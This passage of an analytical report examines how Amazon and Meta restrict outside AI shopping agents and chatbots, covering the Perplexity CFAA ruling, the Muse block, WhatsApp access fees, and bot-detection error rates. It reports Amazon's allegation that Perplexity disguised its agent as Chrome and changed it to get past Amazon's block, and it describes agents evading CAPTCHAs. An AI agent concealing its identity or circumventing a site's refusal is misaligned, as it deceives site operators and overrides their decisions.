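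If the claim is true, the update is harder to defend than the missing label. A browser maker can argue that it owes nobody a label, but getting around a block within a day means knowingly overriding the site's refusal. Perplexity also had an understandable reason to leave its agents unlabelled, since Amazon had already refused them and a label would only have shown Amazon which sessions to stop.

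Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. It argued that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's earlier legal threat bullying and a danger to user choice.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, a company has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and by doing so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to succeed and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She reasoned that Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, even if customers had given theirs.

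The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so under that reasoning, criminal law would have backed a platform's choice of whose agents to admit, even if the platform made that choice to protect its own agent. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on August 4. It did not need to decide whether Amazon wanted to stifle anyone, because it based its ruling on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

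The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted by the lawyer McCarthy, 2026, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The person accessing Amazon therefore had to be either the customer or Perplexity. The customer's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers never did. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon, so the claim against Perplexity was unlikely to succeed.

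Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held an outside company liable under the CFAA. The judges distinguished that case because Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. They found Comet closer to the browser extension in a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, where the extension collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than that extension did, but in both cases the maker's servers did not connect to the platform's. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

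Amazon also had to show that it would suffer serious harm without an injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges found this weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." The judges ruled on the evidence presented at an early stage, and Amazon may have better evidence at trial.

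The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had urged this outcome in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. EFF says large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who build helpful tools.

The ruling mainly protects one design, in which the agent works through the customer's own computer. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers and logged in to Amazon from there, the customer would notice little difference, but Perplexity's servers would communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges left open whether that would count as access by Perplexity, and whether using a more autonomous agent would. Cooley therefore warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. The distinction is fairly arbitrary for security, since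 a stolen password does as much damage in either design.

### Contracts and blocks after the ruling

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. That leaves contract claims open, and Ropes & Gray lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels as other possible claims. Trespass to chattels is an old tort of interfering with someone's property, which website owners have used to protect their servers.

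LinkedIn has already succeeded this way against hiQ, a data company that scraped its members' public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022, when hiQ consented to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against scraping.

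Amazon's path is less direct, because hiQ had broken an agreement itself, while Amazon's agent terms mostly bind the customer. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted the terms, find another legal theory or act against customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if they are the ones accessing Amazon. He sees no easy answer. If courts enforce every such term, people could unknowingly break the law on ordinary websites. But site owners need some power to refuse hostile visitors, even though they tend to claim more than they need.

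The decision doesn't require Amazon to admit Comet, so Amazon can keep trying to detect and block the Assistant, and it needs no legal theory to do so. Amazon's loss may therefore make its policing harder to check. Amazon had to produce evidence of harm to get an injunction, and judges found that evidence weak. It can block a session without any evidence, and a blocked customer can't easily ask for it.

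Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, and the appeals court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Constantin adds that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. If the disputed statement was about how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, the accusation matters a great deal, because the Ninth Circuit relied on that fact.

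### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon had begun blocking a second company's agent the evening before. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can make purchases when its user authorises them. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. On September 20 Amazon began using a popup to tell people who sent Muse to its store that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed." The wording reflects the position after the Perplexity ruling, because the customer made the agreement and is therefore the one in breach.

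Constantin lists several reasons Amazon gave. Meta had never told Amazon that Muse would enter the store. Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials and, according to Amazon, scrapes account data. Agents also bypass the personalisation on Amazon's pages and may show people products that don't reflect their shopping history. Amazon spokeswoman Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said also have to respect the decisions of restaurants and airlines.

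Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block, but when it launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that Meta's account partly contradicts Amazon's, though both could be true. Meta's cloud can store a password that the AI model never reads, which protects the customer if someone tricks the model into revealing secrets, but not if someone breaks into Meta's systems. Amazon's objection is therefore reasonable, though it applies more to Muse than to Comet.

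The same design may also weaken Meta's legal position. Muse runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so its requests presumably reach Amazon from Meta's machines, not the customer's. That is close to the situation the Ninth Circuit left open. It probably also makes Muse easier to spot, since traffic from a data centre stands out more than traffic from a home. Amazon evidently recognised at least some Muse sessions without a label, which makes its demand for one seem less urgent.

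Amazon and Meta are business partners, as Constantin points out, so they had more reason than most companies to settle the matter quietly. They also compete for advertising. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored listings. Amazon didn't give lost advertising as a reason for the block, but it did mention personalisation, which helps shoppers find what they like and helps Amazon sell. In the earlier threshold example, a harmless session with an outside agent was worth less to the shop than one with its own assistant. Amazon says shoppers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and it expects Rufus to bring in more than $10 billion in yearly sales. The 60% probably overstates Rufus's effect, since people who ask an assistant about kettles may already intend to buy one.

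The block alone doesn't show that Amazon was protecting its revenue, because a shop with no advertising and no assistant of its own might also have blocked an unlabelled agent that stores its customers' passwords. Amazon may also be open to a deal. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that the company was looking for ways to work with outside agents.

Shopify faces the same security problems with different incentives. An agent that buys from a shop running on its software brings the merchant a sale and probably loses Shopify little advertising revenue. That may explain why Shopify welcomed Muse. Goswami, by contrast, puts Amazon among the retailers that want to keep human attention so they can sell it to advertisers. Shopify still sets limits, and has added a default "Robots & Agent policy" to its merchants' sites to deter unauthorised scraping.

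### Amazon's agent on other people's sites

Amazon's own agent is also an outside agent when it shops on other retailers' sites. Through a feature called Shop Direct, Amazon shows its customers products from other retailers' websites, some with a "Buy for Me" button. According to Amazon, the customer confirms the order in Amazon's app, and an AI agent then checks out on the retailer's site using the customer's name, address and payment details. The retailer handles delivery and returns. Amazon says it designed the agent to work transparently and that brands can choose whether to take part.

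Many retailers didn't know they had that choice. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026) reports that Angie Chua, who runs a stationery brand and had deliberately stayed off Amazon, noticed unusual orders in late December 2025 from an email address ending in "buyforme.amazon." Amazon had listed Chua's products without asking. To get out, Chua had to find an FAQ page and send an email. After Chua posted a video about the listings, Amanda Stewart, who owns a children's clothing shop, found that Amazon was offering the shop's 4,000 products.

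Amazon responded that the programmes help customers find products it doesn't sell and help businesses win new sales, that feedback had been positive, and that it promptly removes any business that emails to opt out. It takes no commission on these purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026). The feature covered more than 500,000 products by January 2026, and more than 180 small businesses had contacted Chua after finding their products on Amazon. Chua's case therefore wasn't an isolated mistake, but a complaint rate can't be calculated from these numbers, since many retailers may never have noticed and others may have been glad of the orders.

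### How far the double standard goes

Critics said Amazon contradicts itself by sending its agent to other shops uninvited while blocking other companies' agents from its own. The criticism is stronger on some points than on others.

Amazon says agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. By that standard it behaves better than Meta and Perplexity, because it leaves when a merchant asks, while both of them refused when Amazon asked them to stay out. But merchants can't make that decision until they know about the agent, and Amazon doesn't appear to have told Chua or Stewart. Amazon's complaint that Meta never announced Muse applies equally to its own arrival at these shops.

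Amazon also claims more than a right to opt out for its own site. Its Conditions of Use withhold permission for "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices," yet Amazon gathers the same information from other retailers. Amazon says it takes these details from brands' own websites, and the hiQ decision suggests that collecting public information isn't hacking. But that decision would also protect people who copy Amazon's public pages, which Amazon still forbids by contract. Some retailers on Shopify could also argue that Shopify's default policy had already refused on their behalf. The charge against Amazon is largely fair on the question of consent.

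Amazon has a better defence on identification. Its agent orders from an address that includes Amazon's name, which is how Chua discovered the programme. But a shop sees that address only once an order arrives. Amazon's own terms require agents to label every request, and its announcement mentions no such label for Buy for Me. Still, nobody has accused Amazon of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser or changing its software to get around a shop's block, both of which Amazon alleges Perplexity did with Comet.

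The charge is weakest on credentials. Buy for Me uses payment details that the customer has already given Amazon, and Amazon says it needs only what a shopper types in at checkout. Amazon also says it can't see the customer's other orders from the retailer. An agent inside an Amazon account could see years of purchases, saved cards and the addresses of friends. A company can reasonably set stricter conditions for that access than for a one-time purchase from another shop. But a proportionate rule would let outside agents search and compare products freely and restrict them only once they sign in. Amazon's terms instead cover any agent on any of its services.

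The comparison is least favorable to Amazon on harm to the site. Amazon has justified blocking OpenAI's and Google's software by questioning whether AI agents give accurate prices, delivery information and stock levels, but its own Buy for Me made the same kinds of mistakes. Chua had to cancel and refund orders for sold-out or discontinued products, and a listing for a vinyl sticker showed a photo of trousers. A Virginia stationery supplier received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell.

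Even accurate listings caused other losses. One of Stewart's suppliers, which forbids sales on Amazon, found its products there and asked why. Sammy Gorin, an artist, used Buy for Me to buy a product from the wholesale site, where only approved retailers are meant to see prices and where orders are exempt from sales tax. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, Gorin might owe the tax. It isn't clear how Amazon's software obtained the listing, and Gorin's password protection may have had a gap.

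These harms are financially small compared with Amazon's advertising business, but much more concrete than the possibility that Comet might choose the wrong product. The retailers also have far less power than Amazon or eBay to prevent them. Amazon used its own detection systems and a popup to block Muse within days of its launch. eBay is large enough to ban buying agents in its user agreement, and EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* notes that the ban covers Buy for Me. Stewart has had to cancel the orders by hand.

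## How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival chatbots, then charged for access

Amazon and eBay restrict outside agents that log in as shoppers. Rival chatbots, by contrast, reached WhatsApp through an interface that Meta provides, until Meta barred them in its terms. When competition authorities stepped in, Meta let the chatbots back onto WhatsApp in some countries for a fee. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that the fee kept them out as effectively as the ban had.

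### Chatbots on a tool for businesses

The WhatsApp Business API lets a company connect its computer systems to WhatsApp, so that it can send order confirmations or answer questions there. Customers message the company's WhatsApp number as they would a friend's. Makers of AI assistants used the API to offer their chatbots on WhatsApp. Someone who messaged ChatGPT's number got the model's answer in the same chat, without installing another app.

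Under Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), a business that messages a customer first must use a template, such as a marketing message, and usually pays for it. Once a customer has written, the business can reply in its own words for 24 hours, and each new message from the customer restarts the 24 hours. Until October 2026, these replies cost nothing. A chatbot rarely needs to write first, so it could serve people on WhatsApp while paying Meta almost nothing.

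OpenAI reported that 50 million users were talking to ChatGPT through WhatsApp, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*. Perplexity and smaller companies such as Spain's Luzia also had assistants on WhatsApp.

### The October 2025 terms

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms for WhatsApp's business tools. Providers of large language models, general-purpose assistants or similar technologies are now "strictly prohibited from accessing or using" the tools if AI is the main thing they offer there, according to the text quoted in PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. The ban took effect immediately for new companies and on January 15, 2026, for those already on WhatsApp.

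Meta still allowed customer support bots on WhatsApp (Pinsent Masons, 2025). A hotel chain's bot could help a guest change a booking, but a general-purpose assistant that also booked hotels had to leave. OpenAI and Microsoft both withdrew their chatbots.

That left Meta AI, the company's own assistant, which had reached WhatsApp's European users earlier in 2025. Meta built it into the app, so it doesn't depend on the terms for outside businesses. Like Amazon, Meta therefore needed no exemption for its own product.

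The sequence resembles the "open early, closed late" pattern in Besanson's model, in which a company treats outside developers well until they depend on it. But Meta may never have expected chatbots to use a tool meant for shops and airlines, and barred them when it noticed. The timing alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Access at a price

Italy's competition authority acted first. It widened an existing investigation of Meta in November 2025, and in December it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants while the investigation continued. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. In the meantime, Meta charged AI companies €0.0572, or about 7 US cents, for each reply to a user in Italy, starting on February 16, 2026.

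The European Commission had opened its own investigation on December 4, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. On February 9 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the case against a company so that it can reply. According to the Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026), Meta was probably dominant in consumer messaging and probably abusing that position by refusing access.

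Meta responded on March 4 by offering access across Europe for 12 months at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per reply, depending on the country, as Dataconomy reported. It began charging on March 11.

Meta charged for each message an assistant sent. *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers one prompt with three short messages, for which its maker pays three times. For an Italian user who receives ten messages a day, the maker would owe Meta about €17 a month, on top of the cost of running the AI model. The bill would be about €15 at the lowest European rate and almost €40 at the highest. A company that offers its assistant for free would have to cover this cost for every regular user, though it could reduce the bill by sending each answer as one long message.

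Meta confirmed in the March version of its policy that other businesses paid nothing for the same kind of reply at the time. If a retailer's support bot and a rival assistant sent the same person the same sentence, only the assistant's maker would pay.

On April 15 the Commission sent Meta further objections, describing the new policy as "in effect equivalent" to the ban (European Commission, 2026, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). It also extended its case to Italy. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, later called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave reporters no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Counting how many assistants returned, and how many messages they sent, during the two months when Meta charged across Europe would test these claims directly.

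The economic reasoning doesn't depend on that count. A fee shuts out a rival when it exceeds what the rival can earn from the message. The same fee wouldn't shut out Meta AI, because even if Meta charged its own assistant, the money would stay inside Meta. In the earlier kettle example, a charge equal to what the shop lost to an outside agent removed the shop's reason to block it. But a charge that large may be more than a rival can pay, in which case it shuts the rival out even though the platform has no reason to ban it.

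### The order of June 9

On June 9, 2026, before finishing its investigation, the Commission ordered Meta to restore within five working days the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free replies. This was an interim measure, a temporary order that binds a company while the authority decides whether it broke the law.

The legal test has two main parts. The conduct must infringe competition law "at first sight," which requires a convincing initial case but not full proof. There must also be an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Kirkwood, citing the lawyer Brian Cullen, adds that the order must be proportionate after the authority weighs the interests on each side.

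The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) dates Meta's dominance in messaging across the EEA to at least January 2023. The Commission objected that Meta had closed infrastructure it had developed for outsiders and previously opened to them. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the earlier access matters. If a company has never given rivals access, refusing it is generally abusive only when they can't compete without it. The threshold can be lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. The lower threshold protects businesses that relied on the access, but it may also encourage platforms to keep new interfaces closed from the start.

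On the second part, the Commission argued that small companies can still challenge large ones in AI assistants. If they lose users and data now, a ruling several years later might not bring them back. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, also defended the order as proportionate because Meta only had to return to its earlier practice and didn't have to build anything.

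Meta had stopped charging in Europe on May 13. It had offered a month of free access, according to Hancock (2026), in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, so the offer would have run out within days of the order. The Commission's order requires Meta to keep access free until the final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

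This was only the second such order under the EU's current competition regulation. The first, in 2019, made the chipmaker Broadcom stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. The Commission has had this power in some form since 1980, but has to show irreparable harm before it happens. Several people interviewed for a review of EU enforcement, including one of the Commission's case managers, considered that standard too demanding. National authorities face a lower standard, which helps explain why Italy acted first.

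Courts can also undo the order. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a health data company. A court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning, and the Commission eventually withdrew them. That risk has to be weighed against the slowness of ordinary cases, which take almost four years on average to reach a decision. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping results in 2010 and won the last appeal in 2024.

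Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. Steptoe expects the appeal to challenge the claims of urgency and irreparable harm. The main investigation continues, and in it the Commission must meet the full standard of proof. Steptoe thinks the outcome will depend on whether assistant providers need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive, though that question would matter less if the courts accept a lower threshold for cases where a company withdraws access it had given.

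### How other authorities dealt with the price

In Brazil, Luzia and a second assistant, Zapia, filed their complaint with the competition authority, CADE (2026), on November 21, 2025. CADE suspended Meta's new terms on January 12. A federal judge let the suspension stand, reasoning that a ban on competing chatbots would give Meta AI an "artificial monopoly" inside WhatsApp. CADE's tribunal confirmed the suspension on March 4. Meta then announced that it would charge $0.0625 per reply from March 11, the same as its price for a marketing message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*.

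Brazil's first decision had suspended the terms, and Meta could say it had complied. CADE's tribunal rejected that interpretation in May. Its rapporteur, the member who prepared the case, found that per-message charges had materially changed the conditions of access. CADE said compliance meant letting the chatbots work as before, with no additional charge. Meta's fee policy still listed the Brazilian charge on October 15.

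Türkiye's order covered price as well as access. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) announced the case in June. The order required Meta to let rival assistants operate on WhatsApp without "de facto or economic obstacles," according to News Times' *Meta faces Turkish competition probe over AI practices* (2026). Meta opened WhatsApp to them in Türkiye on October 15 and doesn't charge them for access.

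The table gives the position in mid-October 2026. The country code of the user's phone number decides which row applies.

| User's number | What rival assistants have paid per reply | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €0.0572 from February 16 to May 12 | Free |
| Rest of the EEA | €0.0490 to €0.1323 from March 11 to May 12 | Free |
| Brazil | $0.0625 from March 11 | Charged |
| Türkiye | Nothing | Free |
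| All other countries | No access | Barred |

Meta's policy is to admit general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it, so the ban still stands in India and the United States. Where authorities required access but did not address its price, Meta set the price. Access became free in Türkiye, where the order covered economic obstacles, and in Europe, where the Commission had told Meta in April that it intended to restore the old terms. A duty to grant access therefore achieves little if the platform can set the price.

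### Meta's defence

Meta says it designed the API for companies to communicate with their customers, not to distribute standalone assistants, as Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants* reports. In Brazil it also argued that chatbots could overload the app's infrastructure, according to CADE. These arguments are stronger together. Letting businesses reply for free makes commercial sense when they also pay to send marketing messages. An assistant that only replies adds traffic but brings Meta no revenue, and any company might object to carrying that traffic for free.

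Meta has the records to show whether the assistants' traffic was a strain. It could support the claim with figures from before October 2025 showing how many messages the assistants sent, how close the system came to its capacity, whether other businesses' messages slowed down and what extra capacity would have cost. It would also need to explain why a cap on messages from each number wouldn't have solved the problem. The claim would look weak if the assistants accounted for little of the traffic, or if nothing improved when they left in January 2026. It can also be tested in Europe, where Meta now records AI providers' messages in a separate category and has let them send replies free since May. If many assistants came back and the service kept working normally, strain can't justify a ban.

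The public evidence suggests that strain wasn't the main reason. Meta's terms restricted bots by purpose rather than message volume, so a large retailer's support bot could answer a million questions while a new assistant with a thousand users had to leave. The European fee was also 2.7 times as high in the most expensive country as in the cheapest, a difference that server load is unlikely to explain. In its full decision, published on October 20, the Commission rejected the argument that technical pressures justified exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

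Meta also denies that assistants need WhatsApp. It told reporters that the Commission "incorrectly assumes" the API is a key distribution channel for chatbots. This is plausible for ChatGPT, because OpenAI could send its WhatsApp users to its own app and ChatGPT dominates chatbot traffic on the web. It would help to know how many of those 50 million users switched. Luzia and Zapia are in a weaker position and argued that Meta's terms could close the Brazilian market for AI services built around messaging.

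Meta's last objection was that the Commission had decided to let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay." In June, when Meta said this, those European companies paid for templates but not for replies, which are most of what a chatbot sends. OpenAI does benefit from the order, but WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reports that the first complaints came from small companies, including the Interaction Company, which makes the assistant Poke, and the French startup Agentik.

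The objection became stronger on October 1, when Meta began charging all businesses for replies after the first 1,000 a month, except AI providers in Europe, which remain exempt under the old terms. A chatbot maker with millions of users therefore pays nothing for replies there, while a busy German furniture shop has to pay. Meta created this difference by changing its prices, but the order will keep it in place as long as the order is in force.

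An obvious remedy would be to charge AI providers what other businesses pay for the same reply. Meta puts that price at about 0.68 US cents in Brazil, roughly a ninth of the fee it announced for AI providers. This rule would be easy to check and would end the alleged subsidy.

But Meta also sets the price for everyone else, and since July it has sold businesses its own AI agent for customer service. It charges about 4 to 5 cents per reply from that agent, including delivery. Meta estimates that a comparable outside AI model costs a business about 9 cents per reply, plus delivery. That estimate may be too high, since Meta has an interest in making its rivals look expensive. Businesses pay a separate delivery charge only when they use someone else's AI or their own staff. If Meta raised that charge equally for every business, its own agent's price advantage would grow.

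## What the platform can see about automated accounts and outsiders cannot

Anyone can look up Amazon's terms for agents or Meta's fee for chatbots, but bot detection is much harder for an outsider to judge because it runs on the platform's own servers and the platform decides what to publish about it.

### From signals to a decision

A detector starts with signals, which are facts about a visit or an account that tend to differ between people and software. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) group the signals a website can collect from a single visit into three layers. The network layer covers the visitor's internet address and how their software opens an encrypted connection. The request layer covers the headers, short pieces of text that include the user-agent string. The browser layer covers details a script on the page can read,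 such as fonts, plugins and screen size. Together, these signals form a fingerprint that is often distinctive enough to recognise the same software on a later visit. If the visitor stays, the site can also record how they type, scroll and move the mouse.

Social networks have more evidence to use because an account has a history. According to Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, early detectors looked at an account's age, how often it posted, its ratio of accounts followed to followers, and whether it repeated itself. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) separates three levels of detection: the account, the content of its posts, and the campaign, in which many accounts act together. A campaign can be detectable even when each account in it looks ordinary.

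The detector combines the signals into a score, which can estimate either how likely a session is to be automated or how likely it is to be harmful. A shopper's agent buying a kettle, for example, is automated but probably harmless. Most of the signals above measure automation, so a platform that wants to stop harm has to look for other evidence of it, such as a new delivery address or a series of failed passwords.

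The platform then sets a threshold, which may depend on what a session is worth to it, and chooses what happens above that threshold. It can use several thresholds, with a CAPTCHA for middling scores and a block for high ones. A person can solve the CAPTCHA and carry on, but Amazon's terms forbid agents to solve CAPTCHAs, so an agent that obeys those terms is effectively blocked.

### What only the platform knows

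Detection asymmetry is the gap between what a platform knows about automated accounts, including its own, and what outsiders can check. It arises partly because the detector may never check the platform's own agents. Rufus works inside Amazon's store and Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp, so presumably neither has to pass the checks that an outside agent faces. This is reasonable, since a company doesn't need a detector to recognise its own software, but it also means the detector's mistakes never affect exempt agents. If Amazon sent Rufus through the same checks as Comet, a detector that wrongly stopped a third of shoppers' agents would cost Amazon sales, and Amazon would probably fix it quickly.

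The platform also has login records, device details and sometimes payment history for accounts it doesn't run, though it can't be certain which of those are automated. Someone studying a social network from outside has only the public posts, and someone studying a shop has even less, because shoppers' sessions leave no public record. Some site owners can see little more. According to Fayolle and colleagues, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, and the details of its detection are private, so a small shop may not know why its own site turned a customer's agent away.

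The platform picks the detection threshold, can change it without telling anyone, and decides which totals to publish. It has a good reason to keep its signals and cut-off scores secret, because fraudsters would use them to get through. That reason doesn't cover error rates, since a fraudster would learn very little from hearing that a detector wrongly stops 30% of shoppers' agents.

A wrong decision mostly harms the shopper and the agent's maker. The platform loses at most one sale, and it keeps that sale if the shopper gives up on the agent and buys the kettle themselves.

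### What a count of blocked bots hides

Suppose a shop receives a million sessions in a day. The numbers in this table are invented. The detector catches nine in ten malicious bots and stops one person in 200, which is good by ordinary standards.

| Who is behind the session | Sessions | Share flagged | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious bots | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
| Shoppers' legitimate agents | 30,000 | 30% | 9,000 |
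| People | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 31,750 |

Only 57% of the flagged sessions are malicious. The other 13,750 are harmless, and 4,750 of those belong to people. Almost all users are people, so even a tiny error rate flags many of them. A legitimate agent is 60 times as likely as a person to be stopped.

The shop can now announce that it blocked 31,750 bots. The claim is wrong about the 4,750 people, but the shop could defend it fairly well because 85% of the flagged sessions were automated. Most readers would still think the shop had stopped 31,750 attacks.

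A much worse detector could produce the same count. Suppose it flagged 10,000 malicious bots, 17,000 legitimate agents and 4,750 people. The total would still be 31,750, but this detector would let in half the attackers and block more than half of the shoppers' agents. A shop that wanted to keep out rival agents would be happy with it, and its press release would report the same total.

Changes in the count are no more informative. If the number of malicious bots doubled, the first detector would flag 49,750 sessions without getting better or worse. The count would also rise if the shop lowered its threshold or if more shoppers started using agents.

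Other common figures have similar problems. The first detector classifies 98.4% of all sessions correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 98% correctly. If the shop measured errors by counting successful appeals, and one in ten of the flagged harmless sessions led to a successful appeal, its records would show 1,375 errors among 31,750 flags. The shop itself might then believe that its error rate was about 4%, when the true rate is 43%.

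The mistake can then lead to more mistakes. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that a detector trained on its own earlier decisions may learn from its false positives and suppress legitimate minority voices. In the example, if the shop wrongly flagged a shopper's agent and never heard about it again, that agent would become another training example of a bad bot.

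### How well detectors can tell agents from people

Researchers have built their own websites, where they know who every visitor is, to test whether AI agents can be identified. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) sent seven AI browsing agents, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's, to a test site to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 usable sessions. The researchers trained a program to identify whether a person or an agent was behind each session, and which agent.

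Wang and colleagues measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most of what it looks for and rarely flags anything else. The shop's detector in the table above would score about 0.70 at finding malicious bots. Their program scored about 0.8 using browser details alone and above 0.99 using behaviour, because people type, scroll and move the mouse far less regularly than the agents did.

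When the program used only browser signals, it mostly erred by mistaking one agent for another. Three of the seven agents sometimes had identical browser fingerprints, and the program tended to assign all those visits to one of them. A shop that relied on browser signals to ban one company's agent could therefore accidentally ban another's.

The scores near 1 would probably drop in a real shop. When Wang and colleagues tested the behavioural program on a task it hadn't trained on, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details brought it back to at least 0.93. The program also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results, and most agents finished a task within three minutes.

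The study also can't show how often such a detector would stop real people. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing, including roughly 109 human sessions. Even a program that made no mistakes on those sessions could have a true error rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 26,000 of the 950,000 people in the example. The people in the study were all undergraduates at one university, which leaves out anyone who uses a screen reader or types with one hand.

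Fayolle and colleagues got good results from a single request, without waiting for any behaviour. They set up nine test sites behind common defences, such as CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, and sent six AI agents to them. Some agents got past every defence, but by combining signals from all three layers, the researchers could tell every agent from a person and from the other agents. Agents that tried to hide were often easier to spot. The human traffic came from the researchers' own machines, so this study also gives a shop little evidence about its false positives.

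Both results suggest that a capable platform can recognise most of today's agents if it wants to, even where off-the-shelf tools fail, but not that it can do so without stopping some of its human customers.

Detecting bots on social networks seems to be harder, at least for people. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day test on a purpose-built social network. Its 80 bots pushed opinions on four topics, such as a wealth tax, and adjusted their behaviour to avoid suspension. Of 225 recruits, 86 took an active part and named the accounts they suspected each day. Their F1 score was about 0.45. Combining their reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone.

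Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. Participants with a master's degree scored 0.07 and those without one scored 0.54, but the second group had only 14 members. The overall finding is more plausible. It matters for outsiders because a real platform has users' reports, its own detector and private account data, while a journalist or researcher usually has a list of public posts. La Gatta and colleagues add that publicly available detection tools often disagree about the same accounts.

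Published scores for social-bot detectors may be too high because tests often compare bots with randomly chosen users. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends comparing bots with harmless people who post just as often, since detectors are likely to mistake these people for bots.

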